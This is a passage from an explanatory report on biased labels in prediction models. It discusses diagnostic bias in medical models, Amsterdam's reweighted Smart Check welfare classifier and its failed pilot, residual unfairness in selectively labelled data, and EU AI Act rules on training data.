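Recent US evidence suggests that this bias is smaller than the one in spending, and that its direction varies. Ibrahim, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in unawareness of cardiovascular disease risk factors*, used a national survey that examines people as well as interviewing them. They counted people as unaware if they met the criteria for a condition but said that no health professional had ever told them they had it. These are the shares for 2021–2023, with 95% confidence intervals:

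| Condition | Black adults unaware | White adults unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25% (18–32%) | 22% (19–25%) |
| High blood pressure | 14% (11–17%) | 16% (14–18%) |
| High cholesterol | 54% (32–76%) | 44% (37–51%) |

Taken at face value, the diabetes figures mean that 75% of Black adults with the condition knew they had it, compared with 78% of white adults. Diagnoses would then understate diabetes among Black adults by about 4% relative to white adults. The $1,801 shortfall in spending equals nearly a quarter of the average white patient's costs in the hospital study. This comparison is rough because the two populations differ and the survey relies on what people remember being told. The interval for cholesterol is also wide enough to include a large gap in either direction.

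A diagnosis also gives little information about how severe an illness is. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, Black adults in the United States are at least as likely as white adults to know they have high blood pressure and to receive treatment, but less likely to have it under control. A count of conditions would be the same for a patient whether or not their high blood pressure was controlled.

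The UK Biobank study shows that a small difference in labels can have a large effect on one group. Jeong and colleagues used models to choose which 10% of undiagnosed people to test for diabetes. The model trained on recorded diagnoses found 32% of the non-white participants whose blood values were in the diabetes range, while the model trained on blood tests found 89%. The result for white participants did not change.

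That improvement required many more tests. The model trained on blood tests selected 74% of non-white participants without a diabetes record, compared with 26% for the other model, and only about 3% of those selected had values in the diabetes range. The blood test itself may also be biased, because it can give higher readings in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. For anaemia, men and people under 55 gained most from the change of label.

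Training a model on later diagnoses does not solve the problem. Jeong and colleagues trained one model to predict who would receive a diagnosis within five years. Of their boosting models, it was the best at predicting later anaemia diagnoses but the worst at identifying people whose blood values were already in the anaemia range.

### When a better label is available

The hospital could replace its label because its records already included diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients. In other cases, a research study or screening programme may have measured the condition in people whether or not a doctor suspected it. Jeong and colleagues suggest using such measurements as the label, or adding the cases they reveal to the recorded ones. The measurements need not cover everyone. When a random 10% of the training participants had blood tests, training on the results worked at least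 as well as correcting a model trained on recorded diagnoses.

The measurements have to be independent of doctors' decisions. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) argues, in a study of heart attacks and related conditions, that using only patients whom doctors chose to test can be misleading. Doctors' selection can make an outcome look predictable among tested patients even when the model's inputs contain little information about it.

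For many outcomes, such as reoffending, no independent measurement exists for each person. Developers then have to either keep the recorded label and apply a repair such as reweighting, or model how the records were produced.

*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach for diseases that get steadily worse. Besides features and diagnoses, it uses test results and the stage of the disease at diagnosis. If doctors test one group less often, they will tend to find its cases later.

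In the simulation, doctors test 10% of people with early disease in each period in a well-monitored group and 5% in the other. In both groups, 10% of untreated early cases become advanced in each period. With long enough follow-up, doctors would catch 53% of cases early in the first group and 34% in the second. The method uses patterns like this to estimate the testing rates, then estimates who would have received a diagnosis if everyone had been tested as often as the well-monitored group. A new model trains on those estimated labels.

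In the simulation, an uncorrected model underestimated risk in the less-tested group, which had 1.34 times as many cases as predicted. The correction reduced this ratio to 1.02. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in British health records, where doctors tested people with diabetes far more often than others. For patients without diabetes, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01. The kidney disease result is weaker evidence because nobody can observe the diagnoses that more testing would have produced, so the case count presumably came from the method's own estimates.

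The correction can only bring a group up to the standard of the well-monitored group, and it does not recover cases missed in the well-monitored group itself. It also assumes that the disease progresses at the same rate in both groups. If doctors tested both groups equally but the disease progressed about twice as fast in one, they would catch the same 34% of that group's cases early, and the method could correct for a difference in care when the actual difference was in the illness.

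## Amsterdam's welfare screening: reweighting in use

Welfare offices seldom have anything like a blood test that could replace a doubtful label. To choose which benefit applications to investigate, Amsterdam trained a classifier on its past investigations. An early test showed bias against migrants, so the city reweighted the training data. In 2023 it tried the system, called Smart Check, on real applications. The attempt is unusually well documented. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few of the systems public bodies use have been independently evaluated.

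Here, a positive is an application worth investigating. A positive prediction is bad for the applicant because investigators can ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and payments may be late during the investigation.

Much of the evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. The city gave it the models and code, but data protection law prevented it from receiving applicants' records. Lighthouse therefore wrote tests for city staff to run and received totals for each group. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project.

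### How Smart Check worked

Under the old process, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators. In more than half of these investigations, the city found no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to run fewer investigations, find wrongdoing in a larger share of them, and reduce bias.

The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

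The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application had been worth investigating, which the city admitted was partly a matter of interpretation. An application that nobody investigated had no label, even if it contained a serious error. More than half of the training cases were positive, whereas the old process had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

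The Participation Council, a committee that represents benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer features but still opposed the project. In March 2022 the council wrote that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### The city's measure of fairness

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It therefore compared the number of wrongly flagged people in each group with the size of the whole group, a measure called the false positive share. The false positive rate divides the same number by the group's negatives only. The two are related as follows:

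false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

In practice, an office can calculate the false positive share by checking only the people it flags, while the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it didn't flag were negatives.

Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
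| Wrongly flagged, as a share of negatives (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Flags that are wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Dividing the second row by the third gives each group's share of negatives, which is 40% for non-Dutch people and 53% for Dutch people. The recorded base rates are therefore about 60% and 47%.

Lighthouse does not name the data set behind these figures, but they most likely describe the training and test data. Base rates of 60% and 47% are far too high for ordinary applicants, and they fit the past investigations, more than half of which were positives. However, the ratio of 17.68 to 13.70 is also close to the 30% difference that the city later found in a test on recent applications. If the figures do describe the training and test data, 43.88% is a false positive rate among people whom caseworkers had already picked out, and an ordinary non-Dutch applicant with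 a correct application may have had a much lower chance of being flagged.

The choice of measure matters when base rates are this far apart. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch people, compared with 26% for Dutch people. This is because a smaller share of non-Dutch people in these data are negatives, so false positives making up the same share of the whole group are a larger share of its negatives. Among ordinary applicants, where positives are rare, the two measures would be almost the same.

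The last row of the table shows the opposite disparity, since flags on Dutch people were wrong more often. As with COMPAS, either group could use the same predictions to argue that it was treated unfairly.

### Reweighting and the pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers' decisions and found that they, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

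To correct the model, the city gave less weight to positives with a non-Western nationality and more weight to positives with a Western one. For negatives it did the reverse. Kamiran and Calders' reweighing follows the same pattern. If 51% of the training cases were positives, their formula and the base rates above would give non-Dutch positives a weight of 0.85 and non-Dutch negatives 1.22, while Dutch positives would get 1.08 and Dutch negatives 0.92.

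On the 2021–22 applications, the reweighted model had almost equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

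The city did not try to correct the bias against men, and reweighting did not remove it. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. The city had not tested for this. Nationality was not an input to the model, so the weights could change its predictions only by changing how much the 15 features counted. Parents may have had more of the features that came to count against applicants.

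Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 new applications in a pilot, this time with real consequences. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

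The project manager wanted another year to improve the model, but the city official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### Why the bias changed direction

The city had reweighted by nationality but not by sex. On the 2021–22 applications, the reweighted model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged women more often. Reweighting alone can't explain this reversal, because both tests used the same model. Either the applicants had changed, or staff had judged the flagged applications differently, or at least one of the gaps was partly due to chance.

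The applicants may well have changed, because the pilot began at least a year after the last test application. Amsterdam had encountered a similar problem before. In *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, published on the city's research platform, analysts suspected that a different model looked biased because all of its test cases, but not all of its training cases, had begun with a report from a resident.

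Subjective labels could produce a reversal even if the applicants were the same. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch applicants and staff agree that 60 are worth investigating. If staff in the pilot were stricter and agreed with only 50, false positives would rise from 40 to 50, a 25% increase. The city could have tested this by asking staff to judge a mixture of old and new applications with sex and nationality hidden.

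Small samples are another possible cause. The percentages in the table are consistent with as few as 345 non-Dutch people, 61 of them wrongly flagged. With so few people, the false positive share would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, as large as the gap in that share between non-Dutch and Dutch people. But the 18-point gap in false positive rates would be too large to dismiss as chance.

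How easily chance could explain the pilot's gap between men and women depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the ratio would be the same, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

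The threshold is the most likely reason for the excess investigations. Because half the people in the training data were positives, a score of 0.56 overstates an ordinary applicant's chance of being a positive. Suppose that 7% of applicants are positives, and that the training data contain random samples of both positives and negatives. Someone with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of being a positive, by Favier and colleagues' formula for selection bias. To flag only people with a true chance above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

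Lighthouse also thinks the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise. Raising it might also have changed the gaps between groups, since one group may have more people who score just above 0.56. But nobody has shown that the threshold caused the reversal, and the published evidence does not settle which of the other causes did.

### Fair among the investigated, unfair among all applicants

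Another reason to distrust a model that looks fair on past investigations is that past decisions determine whose outcomes are known. Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied this kind of data in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*.

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 people who submitted correct applications. In each group, 200 people have unusual features, such as many past addresses, and the model flags exactly those 200. Caseworkers used to investigate half of the unusual applications in each group, as well as 5% of the ordinary applications in Group 1 and 20% of those in Group 2.

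| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual, investigated | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Ordinary, investigated | 40 of 800 | 160 of 800 |
| Model's false positive rate among those investigated | 71% | 38% |
| Model's false positive rate among everyone | 20% | 20% |

The model treats the groups equally, but in the investigation records it appears biased against Group 1. A developer could equalize the false positive rates in those records by flagging only 54% of Group 1's unusual applications, which would lower Group 1's rate there to 38%. Among all applicants, the false positive rate would then be 11% in Group 1 and 20% in Group 2. The correction would create a bias against Group 2, which caseworkers had needlessly investigated more often.

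Kallus and Zhou prove a general version of this. If an adjustment makes an error rate equal among the selected people, the gap that remains in the whole population is:

(population rate − selected rate) in Group 1 − (population rate − selected rate) in Group 2

The adjusted classifier is fair only if both groups' rates change by the same amount between the selected people and the whole population. Kallus and Zhou also give conditions under which the remaining gap must harm the group that past decision-makers treated more harshly. Roughly, those conditions hold when the decision-makers selected innocent members of that group with less cause for suspicion.

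The pilot's results fit this pattern, because the reweighted model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as caseworkers had. But this is weak evidence, because the city judged its correction on recent applications as well as past investigations. The theorem also would not explain why a gap that had closed on those applications later reappeared, or why the gap between men and women reversed without any adjustment for sex.

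Kallus and Zhou's test used records of New York police stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find one, then set thresholds so that, among people who were stopped, the model targeted 11% of the innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that among innocent people in the city's whole population, it would target 11% of white people, 14% of Black people, 15% of Black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

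These estimates correct only for race and police precinct. Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within each precinct and racial group, people police never stopped resembled those they did stop in every other way, including the officers' reasons for suspicion. Officers record such reasons only when they stop someone, so the percentages are rough.

Their remedy works like the reweighting for patrols in Oakland, but bases the weights on the chance that caseworkers would investigate someone with the same features and group. In the example, unusual applicants get a weight of 2, and ordinary ones get 20 in Group 1 and 5 in Group 2. Both groups then have weighted counts of 200 and 800 and a false positive rate of 20%. Amsterdam's weights had a different purpose. They reduced the link between nationality and the label within the investigated cases, but did not make those cases resemble all applicants.

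An office that keeps every application, investigated or not, can estimate these chances from its own files. The estimate is accurate only if the files contain whatever led caseworkers to investigate. If a caseworker acted on an anonymous tip or a suspicious answer at the counter and nobody recorded it, the weights will be wrong.

### Rotterdam's random investigations

Investigating some people at random avoids this problem, and Rotterdam did this, but it made far less effort than Amsterdam to prevent bias. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked welfare recipients with a model that used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports found that about half of the training cases had a fraud label, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had combined its random investigations with cases from anonymous tips and campaigns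 aimed at particular groups. Age was the most important input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Rotterdam had written code to test for bias but never used it. It also withheld the labels from Lighthouse, so Lighthouse could show that the model gave some groups higher scores but not whether its error rates differed.

A random sample kept separate for testing would have given Amsterdam outcomes for people the model did not flag. It would also have subjected people to the kind of needless investigation the city wanted to prevent. If 3% of applications are positives, investigating 1,000 people at random would find about 30 positives and 970 people who did not need investigating.

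### Does correcting one measure always worsen another?

After reweighting, the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people narrowed, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. Lighthouse says such a result is mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, and that reducing bias under one definition always increases it under another.

This overstates the incompatibility theorem, which rules out only equality on all the measures at once when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Gaps that cannot all be zero can still all get smaller. Suppose that a better feature had allowed Amsterdam's original model to avoid half of its false positives in each group without missing any more positives:

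| | Original gap (points) | Gap with half the false positives (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| Flags that are wrong | 6.3 | 4.7 |

All four gaps narrow, although the base rates are still 60% and 47%. A trade-off is much more likely when a developer has no better information and can only change whom the model flags. For example, raising the threshold for non-Dutch people would bring their false positive rate closer to that of Dutch people. But flags on non-Dutch people were already more reliable than flags on Dutch people, and the higher threshold would tend to widen that gap.

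The theorem also does not explain what happened to parents, because it concerns several measures for one pair of groups, and parents were disadvantaged by a correction made for a different group. A developer can look for such effects by testing more groups, and could add constraints for those groups, but dividing people into more groups leaves fewer in each from whom to estimate an error rate.

### The European Union's rules on training data

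The EU's AI Act will regulate the data behind systems like Smart Check. Its rules for high-risk systems cover those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for welfare benefits. *Article 10* of the Act requires the developers of high-risk systems to:

- state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
- examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs
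- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data and how to address them

The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Where applicable, their statistical properties must suit the groups on whom the system will be used.

Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily. Representative data would have been the hardest requirement to meet, because the city knew the outcomes only of people it had investigated. The first requirement would have obliged the city to say whether its label measured errors in applications or caseworkers' opinions about them.

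Testing for bias requires knowing which group people belong to, but EU law restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The Act makes an exception, which was part of Article 10 when van Bekkum (2024) analysed it in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the exception to a new *Article 4a*.

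Developers of high-risk systems may now use sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must secure the data, limit its reuse, control access and keep it from other parties. They must record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but did not oblige them to test for bias. The list of sensitive data does not include sex or nationality, so tests like Amsterdam's would probably not need the permission.

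The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, Article 10 will apply to uses such as welfare screening from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay is partly because the technical standards for these systems are late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law requires developers to detect and reduce bias without specifying how. A developer could therefore present a reweighted data set as an appropriate measure even if the weights don't correct the bias in the data.
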